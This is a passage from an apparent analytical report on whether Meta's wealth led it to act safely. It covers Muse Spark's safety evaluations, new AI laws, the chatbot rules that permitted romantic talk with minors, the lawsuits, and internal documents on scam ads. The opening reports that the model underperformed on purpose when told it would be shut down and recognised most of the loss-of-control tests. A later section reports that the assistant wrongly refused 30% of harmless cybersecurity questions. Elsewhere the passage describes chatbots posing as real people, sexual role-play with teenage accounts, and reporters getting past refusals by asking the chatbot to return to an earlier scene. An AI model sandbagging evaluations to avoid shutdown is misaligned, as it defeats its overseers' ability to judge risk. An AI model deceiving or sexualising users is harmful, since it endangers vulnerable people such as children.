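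Meta argued that the problem did not affect its decision to launch. On the chemical and biological tests, Muse Spark voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of cases, but it could still underperform on purpose. When Meta told the model that it would be shut down if it showed too much dangerous knowledge, its scores fell by about four percentage points on average, with a clear drop on two of six question sets. Deliberate underperformance matters little for the chemical and biological rating, because Meta had already rated the model high risk before safeguards, but it matters more for loss of control, where Meta based its low rating partly on the model's behavior. When Meta asked Muse Spark whether it was looking at a test, the model recognized 66% of the loss-of-control tasks, about twice the rate for the other two risk areas.

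Meta published the full report 20 days after the launch, but it had announced the main results, including Apollo's finding, on launch day. In its framework, Meta had promised only to publish reports "in a timely manner," so the delay did not clearly break its own rule. However, the early summary was more confident than the full report. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on April 8, said that Meta's tests "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability to become difficult to control. In the full report, Meta admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the tests look credible, and that tests of behavior alone could not rule this out.

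Meta has continued to publish reports as its models have changed. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and puts it at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the first version that outside developers could generally connect to their own software and tools. The model could now take actions, which weakened Meta's reason for discounting the Agentic Misalignment result.

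Muse Wonder, the more capable series that Meta launched in October 2026, is meant for this kind of work, including handling people's messages and private documents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" but, as with Muse Spark, released the model before the full safety report.

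### New laws in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, between the two frameworks, and turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state, send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

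Many of Meta's improvements match this list. In its 2026 framework, Meta uses the same 10^26 figure and promises to explain changes, report on internal use, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law is a more likely cause of these additions than any change in Meta's finances, though new leadership at its AI lab may also have helped.

It is unclear whether SB 53 applied to Muse Spark. Meta treated the model as "frontier" because of its abilities, which doesn't show whether it passed the law's computing threshold. If it did, Meta had to publish a summary by April 8, and its launch-day announcements may have met that requirement. Any penalty would hardly have mattered to Meta, since California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation.

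The European Union's AI Act could cost Meta far more. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. To help companies comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

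Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also said it would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on it. Meta was not alone in complaining, since dozens of large European companies had asked for a delay to the act's rules. But Google, which is also rich, signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and the far poorer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta could have done the same, accepting the safety rules while rejecting the rest. It must still obey the act and show in its own way that it does.

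### Whether the rules restrain Meta

Published documents are good evidence of the process a company says it follows, but they can't show whether that process would make the company do something it would rather avoid. The best evidence of that would be a release that Meta delayed or canceled because of its framework, and Meta has not announced one.

Meta seems to have made some sacrifices for safety. It turned on the chemical and biological safeguards even while testing early versions of Muse Spark on a small share of users. Its protections also made the assistant less useful. In fast mode, the assistant wrongly refused 30% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the underlying model. A company that cared only about pleasing customers would probably not have accepted that, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a launch.

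Under SB 53, California can now penalize Meta for breaking its own framework. This gives Meta's promises more force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company can hardly violate a rule that lets it continue while risks are "acceptable," or a limit that it calls an illustrative example. This may be one reason Meta no longer uses the word "stop," though it has not said so.

Both frameworks deal only with catastrophes. Meta has separate rules for more ordinary harms, including harm to children, and it tested Muse Spark's answers across a broad range of these harms before launch. In the safety report, Meta wrote that its assistant met the company's internal standards in these areas, but it did not publish the standards or the scores.

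## The chatbot rules that allowed romantic talk with minors

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine, deleted the passages and called them a mistake. The company had plenty of spare cash, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for this failure. But Meta had something to lose from stricter rules, because people mainly wanted companionship, often romantic, from its AI characters.

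### What the rules permitted

Meta set out the rules in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. These products were open to anyone aged 13 or over. According to the document, members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Jeff Horwitz described the rules in two Reuters articles from a Pulitzer Prize-winning series, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both.

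| Subject | What Meta allowed | What Meta forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation, romantic role-play, and remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Health | False medical information, such as a useless treatment for advanced cancer | Definitive medical advice, worded as a recommendation |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
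| Real people | False stories about them, with a statement that the story is untrue | Nude images of a celebrity |
| Violent images | Punches and kicks, including between children | Death or gore |

Meta noted in the standards that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." The standards set the limits of what chatbots were allowed to do, so they do not prove that Meta's chatbots flirted with every child who used them. But a trainer who followed the standards would have had no reason to correct a chatbot that flirted with a child.

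The health rule allowed false answers because Meta had no policy requiring its chatbots to give accurate information. Meta also didn't restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings in person, whether the user was an adult or a teenager. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had become confused some years after a stroke, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie." This was a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman.

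Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling content is morally and technically different from letting a user post it. Meta has long defended itself as a host for what other people write, but it can't use that defense for an answer its own product generates under Meta's rules.

### Tests with teenage accounts

Journalists had already tested how the chatbots behaved, which a rulebook can't show. For The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters over several months, starting in January 2025. They used accounts with different user ages, including Instagram accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, and sometimes began by stating the user's age and school grade.

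Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual role-play with the supposed minors, and some steered the conversation toward it. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. They also found chatbot characters that posed as children and would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

Meta called the testing manipulative and said that the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." This objection is partly fair, because the reporters were looking for failures and did not publish a failure rate, so their results don't show how many ordinary teenagers had such conversations. But Meta's own staff had found the same problem. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even after a user said they were 13.

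Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology and entertainment for families, ran a broader test later in 2025. Robbie Torney, one of its directors, told a Senate committee that the group worked with a Stanford mental health laboratory and used accounts modeled on teenagers (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). The testers raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, as well as sex.

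Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* rates the product an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Meta AI gave no crisis information to some testers who posed as teenagers and said they were harming themselves, and it helped plan extreme diets. Its characters claimed to be real people who had seen the user at school. It also refused some harmless requests for emotional support. The testers found that Meta AI handled sexual content much better after Meta's fixes, though it still did not always block explicit role-play.

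Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter limits on children's technology and, like the reporters, it published examples, not failure rates. Still, two groups of testers independently found serious failures without special technical skill. Meta could have run the same tests before it released the products.

Other companies' chatbots shared some of these failures. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a November test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and concludes that none was safe for teenagers seeking mental health support. It also notes that the chatbots had become better at handling open talk of suicide and self-harm.

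### Whether the rules were a mistake

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He said Meta prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that it had enforced the ban inconsistently.

Meta may have made an honest mistake. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, and large companies often have rules that contradict each other. An example involving an eight-year-old is also hard to explain as deliberate policy, because Meta does not allow children under 13 on its platforms.

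However, the passages look intentional. Meta gave several examples of acceptable romantic role-play with a minor and set a separate limit for children under 13, so somebody had thought about how the rules should vary with age. Three departments then approved the rules. Employees also told The Wall Street Journal that Meta had deliberately exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, and that staff had warned at the time how this would affect underage users.

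Meta also had several chances to find the mistake before Reuters did. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal sent Meta examples from the newspaper's tests, and in April it published its findings. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg three days later. On May 27 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and his counterparts in 27 other states asked Meta's chief legal officer whether users under 18 could still have romantic role-play with Meta AI, and whether the company meant to stop it. They wanted an answer by June 10. Anyone who checked the internal rules to reply should have found the passages on romance with children.

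Meta removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them in August, but before the articles appeared on August 14, so the correction took two weeks at most. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Ed Markey took the timing as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety. Markey (2025) called it "inexplicable" that the passages had ever been in the document.

Markey's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Meta's top executives may never have seen the examples, and nobody outside the company knows who wrote them, when, or whether the approvers noticed them. But even if including them was a mistake, it was a serious safety failure that Meta's review process approved them and that the company did not correct them despite months of public criticism.

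### Official pressure and Meta's changes

Governments reacted within days. On August 15, Senator Hawley announced an investigation and demanded every draft of the standards and records of who had changed them and why (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). On the same day, according to PPC Land, Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Texas began investigating Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making chatbot characters, and Character.AI, a start-up that specializes in them. On August 25, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories wrote to Meta, Character.AI and other AI companies (MLex, *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions*, 2025).

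In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The FTC (2025) used a power meant for studies, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak wrote that the study would also cover how much time each age group spends with companion chatbots and how common sexually themed chats are. These figures would be the best evidence of how much usage Meta stood to lose by being stricter.

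Meta made its first changes in April 2025, after hearing the results of The Wall Street Journal's tests. It stopped Meta AI from engaging in sexual role-play with minors' accounts, and 404 Media reported that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio. In its last tests before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often played along when a user merely said they were underage. After the Reuters articles, Meta also limited what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers about self-harm and inappropriate relationships, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*.

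In October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to block AI characters and see which topics their children discussed with them. They said teenagers could already reach only a small group of characters, on subjects such as sports and education, and that Meta would aim to keep its chatbots' answers within what a film for ages 13 and up might contain. Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself.

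In January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The pause included people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Meta said it was working on a better version of the characters and did not cite the danger of the old ones. Markey had first asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots 28 months earlier, in September 2023. The pause removed only part of the risk that Common Sense Media had found, because minors could still use the assistant, which the group had judged as unacceptable as the characters.

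Meta has since concentrated on informing parents. In April 2026 it began showing supervising parents the topics their teenagers discussed with the assistant (*Meta expands parental insights into teens' conversations with AI*, 2026). In July it began alerting parents when their child's conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. *Meta rolls out parental alerts for teens' suicide and self-harm conversations* (Jha, 2026) reports that a person reviews each flagged conversation before Meta alerts the parent. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says the company was using advice from more than 75 clinicians and working on a way to contact emergency services when someone was in immediate danger.

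These alerts are more substantial than a change of wording because they could save lives and need trained reviewers as well as software. However, they reach only parents who have set up Instagram's supervision tools. They do not help teenagers who have inattentive parents or who have lied convincingly about their age.

Meta took almost every step after pressure from journalists or officials. In August 2026 it reached a wider agreement on teenagers' safety with 51 attorneys general, which it announced in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The improvements are still real, but their timing suggests that outside scrutiny prompted changes that Meta's wealth had not.

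### What a stricter rule would have cost

Suppose ten employees had spent two full weeks rewriting the passages on children and checking the rest of the document. At the generous full cost of $1 million a year each used in the earlier staffing estimate:

10 × $1 million × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ $385,000

Meta's operations brought in that much about every two minutes in 2025. Even the poorest serious AI developer could have paid for it.

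Enforcing a rule costs more than writing one, because the company has to work out which users are children, train the chatbot to refuse, and keep testing it. If 100 people had worked on this for a year, they would have cost $100 million, which Meta's operations generated in cash about every eight hours. Meta was buying back its own shares while the rules permitted romantic talk with children. It could have afforded proper enforcement, though a start-up might not have.

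The larger drawback of strict rules was probably lost engagement. According to employees who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, Meta began with strict limits on racy conversation. At a 2023 hacking conference where people competed to make chatbots misbehave, Meta's proved much harder to provoke than its rivals' but also more boring. Product managers told their staff that so much caution had annoyed Zuckerberg, and Meta then relaxed the limits.

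Meta's product staff had tried to interest people in using chatbots for homework and travel plans, but people still used AI characters mainly for companionship, often with a romantic side. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) describes companion apps as a lucrative use of generative AI. Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that the best way to keep people coming back is to exploit their wish for attention and approval. Current and former employees said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Meta did not comment on what Zuckerberg told his managers about chatbots, but a spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

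Nobody outside Meta knows how much chatbot use it would have lost by banning romantic chats with minors. If the ban had cost 0.1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, the loss would have been about $200 million, less than half a percent of that year's free cash flow. That estimate is probably too high, since the chatbots were not yet very popular and earned little. Meta could easily have afforded the loss, but a company that wants to grow may still be unwilling to accept it, especially if its chief executive thinks chatbots will be the next great social product and fears falling behind.

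The pursuit of engagement explains some of the rules better than others. Meta had little to gain from a chatbot that recommends a useless cancer treatment or writes an argument for racial inferiority. Those rules seem more likely to have come from carelessness or a general wish to refuse fewer requests. The anonymous employees may also have had their own reasons for blaming Zuckerberg. But neither carelessness nor the pursuit of engagement implies that Meta was short of money.

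The case is therefore strong evidence against the claim that money is enough to make a company behave well. To learn whether money helps on average, we need to know whether a poorer company did worse.

### Character.AI, a much poorer company

Character.AI offers a partial comparison. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion, while Meta produced more than $50 billion in free cash flow in 2024. Both companies let teenagers talk to characters with invented personalities, and both received the letter from the attorneys general and the FTC's orders. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) found that Character.AI also posed unacceptable risks to people under 18.

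The shared "unacceptable" rating does not prove that the two companies were equally careless, because it can cover both bad and much worse products. Character.AI faced more serious legal claims. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued it, alleging that one of its chatbots had caused his suicide, and other families brought similar cases. Character.AI said that it told users its characters were not real people and had added protections for children. In January 2026, it and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to The American Bazaar.

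This could mean that a poorer company took less care, as the financial-pressure hypothesis predicts. It could also mean that people spent longer with Character.AI's characters, since its whole business was conversation, while most of Meta's users came for other things. Without figures for how many minors used each product and for how long, we can't compare the harm fairly.

The companies' later decisions fit the hypothesis less well. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, about three months before Meta announced its pause. The change put a far larger share of Character.AI's business at risk. But the lawsuits had given it an urgent reason to act, so the decision may have been driven more by legal danger than by good intentions.

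Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The failure shows that a start-up's fear of going out of business can be realistic. It does not show that caution ruined the company, because although stricter rules for minors probably reduced its income, it also had legal costs and large competitors. Still, Character.AI could truthfully have said that losing its teenage users might threaten its survival, whereas Meta allowed the same kind of conversation without facing that risk.

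## What internal records and governance suggest about causes other than cash

Meta's internal messages from 2024 and 2025 show senior people rejecting safety measures that the company could easily afford. Their reasons included adults' freedom to choose, the advertising revenue Meta would lose, and Zuckerberg's wishes. The documents that mention a shortage of resources are mostly from 2022 and 2023, and Meta had caused that shortage by moving resources to other projects. The records point to profit-seeking and Zuckerberg's judgment more than to financial need, although Meta's critics chose which records became public.

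### What staff wrote about AI characters

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram from sexual exploitation. Through the lawsuit, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained emails and messages from Meta about the AI characters it launched in early 2024. He made some of these records public in a court filing in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to companion chatbots after safety staff warned that the chatbots could have sexual conversations.

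The warnings came early and from senior people. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible," according to LexisNexis' copy of the article. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors." Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, feared that teenagers might use AI companions mainly for sexual conversation. He asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that and expected a public backlash.

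We know Zuckerberg's position only secondhand, because none of the messages in the filing were his. In February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using characters under 18 for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the AI off. The employee added that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused and had said it was Zuckerberg's decision.

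Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents." He said that even the chosen extracts clearly showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. Stone is right about those two limits, but a ban on explicit talk with younger teenagers still permits romantic talk with them, and perhaps explicit talk with older ones. In March 2024, two employees mentioned that staff were working on romance chatbots for users under 18. The Content Risk Standards that Reuters later exposed are at least consistent with a policy of banning explicit talk with younger teenagers but allowing romantic talk.

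Meta also defended its record on parental controls in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. It said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it had announced more controls in October 2025. But seeing that a child uses a chatbot doesn't let a parent turn it off, and Meta announced the added controls 19 months after the employee described the refusal.

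In the passages that Reuters quoted, nobody argues that parental controls would cost too much, which would have been a poor argument in 2024, when Meta had plenty of cash. The only reason anyone attributes to Zuckerberg is a principle. According to the meeting summary, he wanted to frame the "narrative" around choice and non-censorship. He may have believed in the principle, or he may have thought it the most respectable way to present a product that he wanted people to use more. We can't tell which from a summary that somebody else wrote.

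### How the New Mexico case ended

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations, so Meta owed $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares the result to an order to clean up pollution. Meta must pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

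The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) devotes only a few paragraphs to chatbots. Judge Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent considerable time at trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He thought such misuse was to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots, and adults there from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor.

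These orders may not take effect for a long time, because Meta said it would appeal and its duties are on hold during an appeal as long as it pays a bond. Torrez expects the appeal to last "months, if not years," according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Biedscheid refused to appoint an outside monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

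The judgment contains no finding on what Zuckerberg decided about chatbots, so it doesn't settle how to read the 2024 messages. Biedscheid did find that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. That finding concerns Facebook and Instagram as a whole. It is more reliable than the extracts in the January filing because he reached it after hearing both sides' evidence.

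### A limit on what fighting scams could cost

In late 2025 Reuters published two articles, also available from The Pulitzer Prizes, about leaked Meta documents on scam advertising. The documents concern fraud, not AI, but they show more directly than the chatbot messages how Meta weighed a known harm against revenue.

Late in 2024, Meta estimated that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Advertisers below that threshold who still seemed likely to be scammers could stay if they paid more. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in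 charge told the team. Fortune (2025) reports that when staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact."

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that the vetting team could cost Meta, first half of 2025 | $0.135 billion |
| Penalties that Meta expected for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Revenue every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk | $3.5 billion |
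| Meta's purchases of its own shares, first half of 2025 | $22.9 billion |

Meta limited how much money the team could cost it, and spent about 170 times that limit on buying back its own shares. A company that needed scammers' money to survive would not have given so much cash to its shareholders. The limit is therefore good evidence that a rich company will accept harm to its users to make more profit.

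The limit was a little looser than it looks, because Meta sells its advertising space by auction. If a scammer would pay $10 for a space and the next bidder would pay $8, Meta loses only $2 by banning the scammer. At those hypothetical prices, the team could have removed $675 million of scam ads before reaching the limit. But that is less than a tenth of the about $8 billion that Meta expected to earn from scams and banned goods in six months. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers also counted toward the limit.

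Stone objected to both figures. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found a lower number, which he declined to give. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These are reasonable points, but the manager who warned the team to be cautious seems to have treated the limit as real. Even if scams brought in only half of what Meta first estimated, $135 million would have been small in comparison.

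Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from advertising for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. It would not have set those targets if it had cared only about revenue. But it had decided against a rapid crackdown, partly because a sudden loss of revenue might upset its business projections. This suggests some concern for investors' expectations, as well as a wish for profit.

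The second article describes a team that went faster. Meta's sales to Chinese advertisers exceeded $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck." Meta later disbanded the team. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, but by the middle of 2025 the share in China was back up to about 16%.

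At 2024 sales, the ten-point reduction was worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 3.5% of that year's free cash flow. Meta could have given that up without cutting anything else.

The leaked documents also contain the best evidence of a shortage. According to a plan for the first half of 2023, Meta laid off everyone who handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on." These staff were short of resources because Meta had chosen to spend its resources elsewhere, though Stone said the company had since greatly increased the number of staff working on scam ads.

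### What chosen documents can prove

New Mexico's lawyers picked the chatbot messages to win a lawsuit, and somebody gave Reuters the scam documents for reasons we don't know. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, an opponent who can search several years of messages will probably find some that look terrible. Such extracts can prove that something happened at least once, but they don't show how often it happened or how often Meta took the safer course. If Zuckerberg approved twenty safety measures in 2024 and rejected one, New Mexico had every reason to file the messages about the rejection.

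A remark about the boss in a chat between colleagues depends more on context than a revenue limit in a planning document does, because the remark could be gossip or a misunderstanding. Stone disputed how strict the limit was but did not deny that the figure existed.

Meta also creates evidence against itself by studying its own problems, as it did when it estimated its revenue from scams. A company that never counted its scam ads would have no such estimate to leak, but it would not be any safer. If leaks lead companies to stop measuring these problems, outsiders will know even less.

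Meta's internal documents are evidence of its motives, but the biggest difficulty is the lack of comparable records from other companies. Character.AI agreed to settle the families' lawsuits in January 2026, which made it less likely that a trial would expose its internal messages about teenagers. No similar collection of messages about companion chatbots is public for OpenAI or Google. Their executives may have overruled their own safety staff just as often, so the documents can't show that Meta's motives were unusual.

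### A business built on engagement

Meta's desire for engagement probably helped loosen its chatbot rules, and the New Mexico trial produced strong evidence that the same incentive shaped Instagram. In a 2020 presentation, Meta's staff used a diagram to show that fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who has become a prominent critic of Meta, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests," and said this included adults whose interest is little girls. In a 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children, Meta found that teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers," adults who win a child's trust to abuse them.

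Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, told the court that Meta could have given its recommendation systems other goals, such as safety or what users say they value. The harm was therefore not an unavoidable result of algorithmic recommendation.

But the same incentive affects every company that sells attention. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm, and that more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. Engagement may explain why social media companies behave differently from, say, software companies, but not why Meta would be worse than its competitors. It also explains little about model testing, since almost nobody uses an assistant for longer because it can help make a weapon.

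If engagement is the cause, Meta is likely to be careless where caution reduces use and more careful elsewhere. A company short of cash is likely to do nearly the reverse, keeping cheap rules for its chatbots and cutting elaborate tests that customers won't notice. Meta's behavior in 2024 fits the engagement explanation. It tested whether Llama 3.1 could help people plan chemical and biological attacks, but it rejected parental controls and allowed romantic chatbots for teenagers.

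### Zuckerberg's voting control

Meta has two main classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of those. Someone who owns 13 of every 100 shares, all of them Class B, has 130 votes to everyone else's 87, or 60% of the total, which is roughly Zuckerberg's position. Outside shareholders have often supported proposals to give every share one vote, but he can defeat them alone. He can also replace the directors, who are supposed to supervise him as chief executive.

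At most public companies, a chief executive who ignored the heads of child safety and global policy would run some risk of the board stepping in, but Zuckerberg ran very little. The phrases "Mark decision" and "follow-up from Zuck" suggest that staff treated his opinion as final, and Clegg, one of the company's most senior people, apparently could not change its approach to AI companions.

Any chief executive can reject a product feature, so Mark Zuckerberg's voting control matters only if a more independent board would have overruled him. Nobody has shown that the directors knew about the dispute over parental controls. Directors who answered to ordinary shareholders might also have wanted more revenue from chatbots. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, yet Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise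 scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Founder control seems to make a company's conduct depend more on the founder.

If Zuckerberg's control of Meta explains its conduct, that conduct should change when he changes his mind, even if the company's finances stay the same. The financial-pressure hypothesis instead predicts changes that follow the budget, even while his views stay the same. In 2025 he announced that Meta would be more careful about which models it published. Meta still had plenty of spare cash at the time, so the announcement is weak evidence for the control explanation.

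### Weak penalties

A company may break the rules because doing so is profitable. In a November 2024 document, Meta's staff concluded that the $3.5 billion the company earned every six months from legally risky scam ads almost certainly exceeded the likely cost of settling with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to take action. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

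If regulators fined Meta $1 billion every year for these ads, Meta would still keep $6 billion of the $7 billion they brought in. That is revenue, not profit, but showing an extra ad costs Meta very little. The fine would have to be about seven times as large, or as frequent, to make the ads unprofitable.

Child safety penalties were also small for Meta until recently. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, and the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) describes them as the first time a social media company has had to answer for products that endanger children. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the awards equal about six days of profit. Its shares fell half a percent after the August ruling, according to Ortutay and Yu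 (2026).

The penalty in New Mexico's separate privacy case is much harder to dismiss. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a jury counted almost 44 million violations, which at $5,000 each could have cost Meta $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had asked for $3.45 billion and argued that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the misleading statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The debt grows by 15% a year, about $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. Another 46 states and two territories settled their cases for $459 million in total.

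The $25 billion penalty does not disprove the claim that weak penalties encouraged Meta's earlier conduct, because few people at the company could have expected it when they were writing chatbot rules in 2024. There is also some evidence that legal pressure works. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for teenagers during the child safety case. Those improvements could have come from public criticism or new technology, but the timing fits the lawsuit well.

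The $25 billion penalty allows an unusually clean test because it would both leave Meta with less money and make misconduct look more expensive. Meta should now become more careful if weak penalties were the problem, but paying should make it less careful if a shortage of cash makes companies careless. The test will take time, since Torrez expects an appeal to last three or four years. Because the case was about misleading statements, Meta might also respond by making weaker promises rather than improving its conduct.

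### Trailing competitors

Zuckerberg's fear of being left behind may explain the chatbot decisions better than any plan to make money from the chatbots, since they earned little at the time. The evidence is secondhand, from employees who told The Wall Street Journal that he had complained of missing out on Snapchat and TikTok and had said he would not miss out again.

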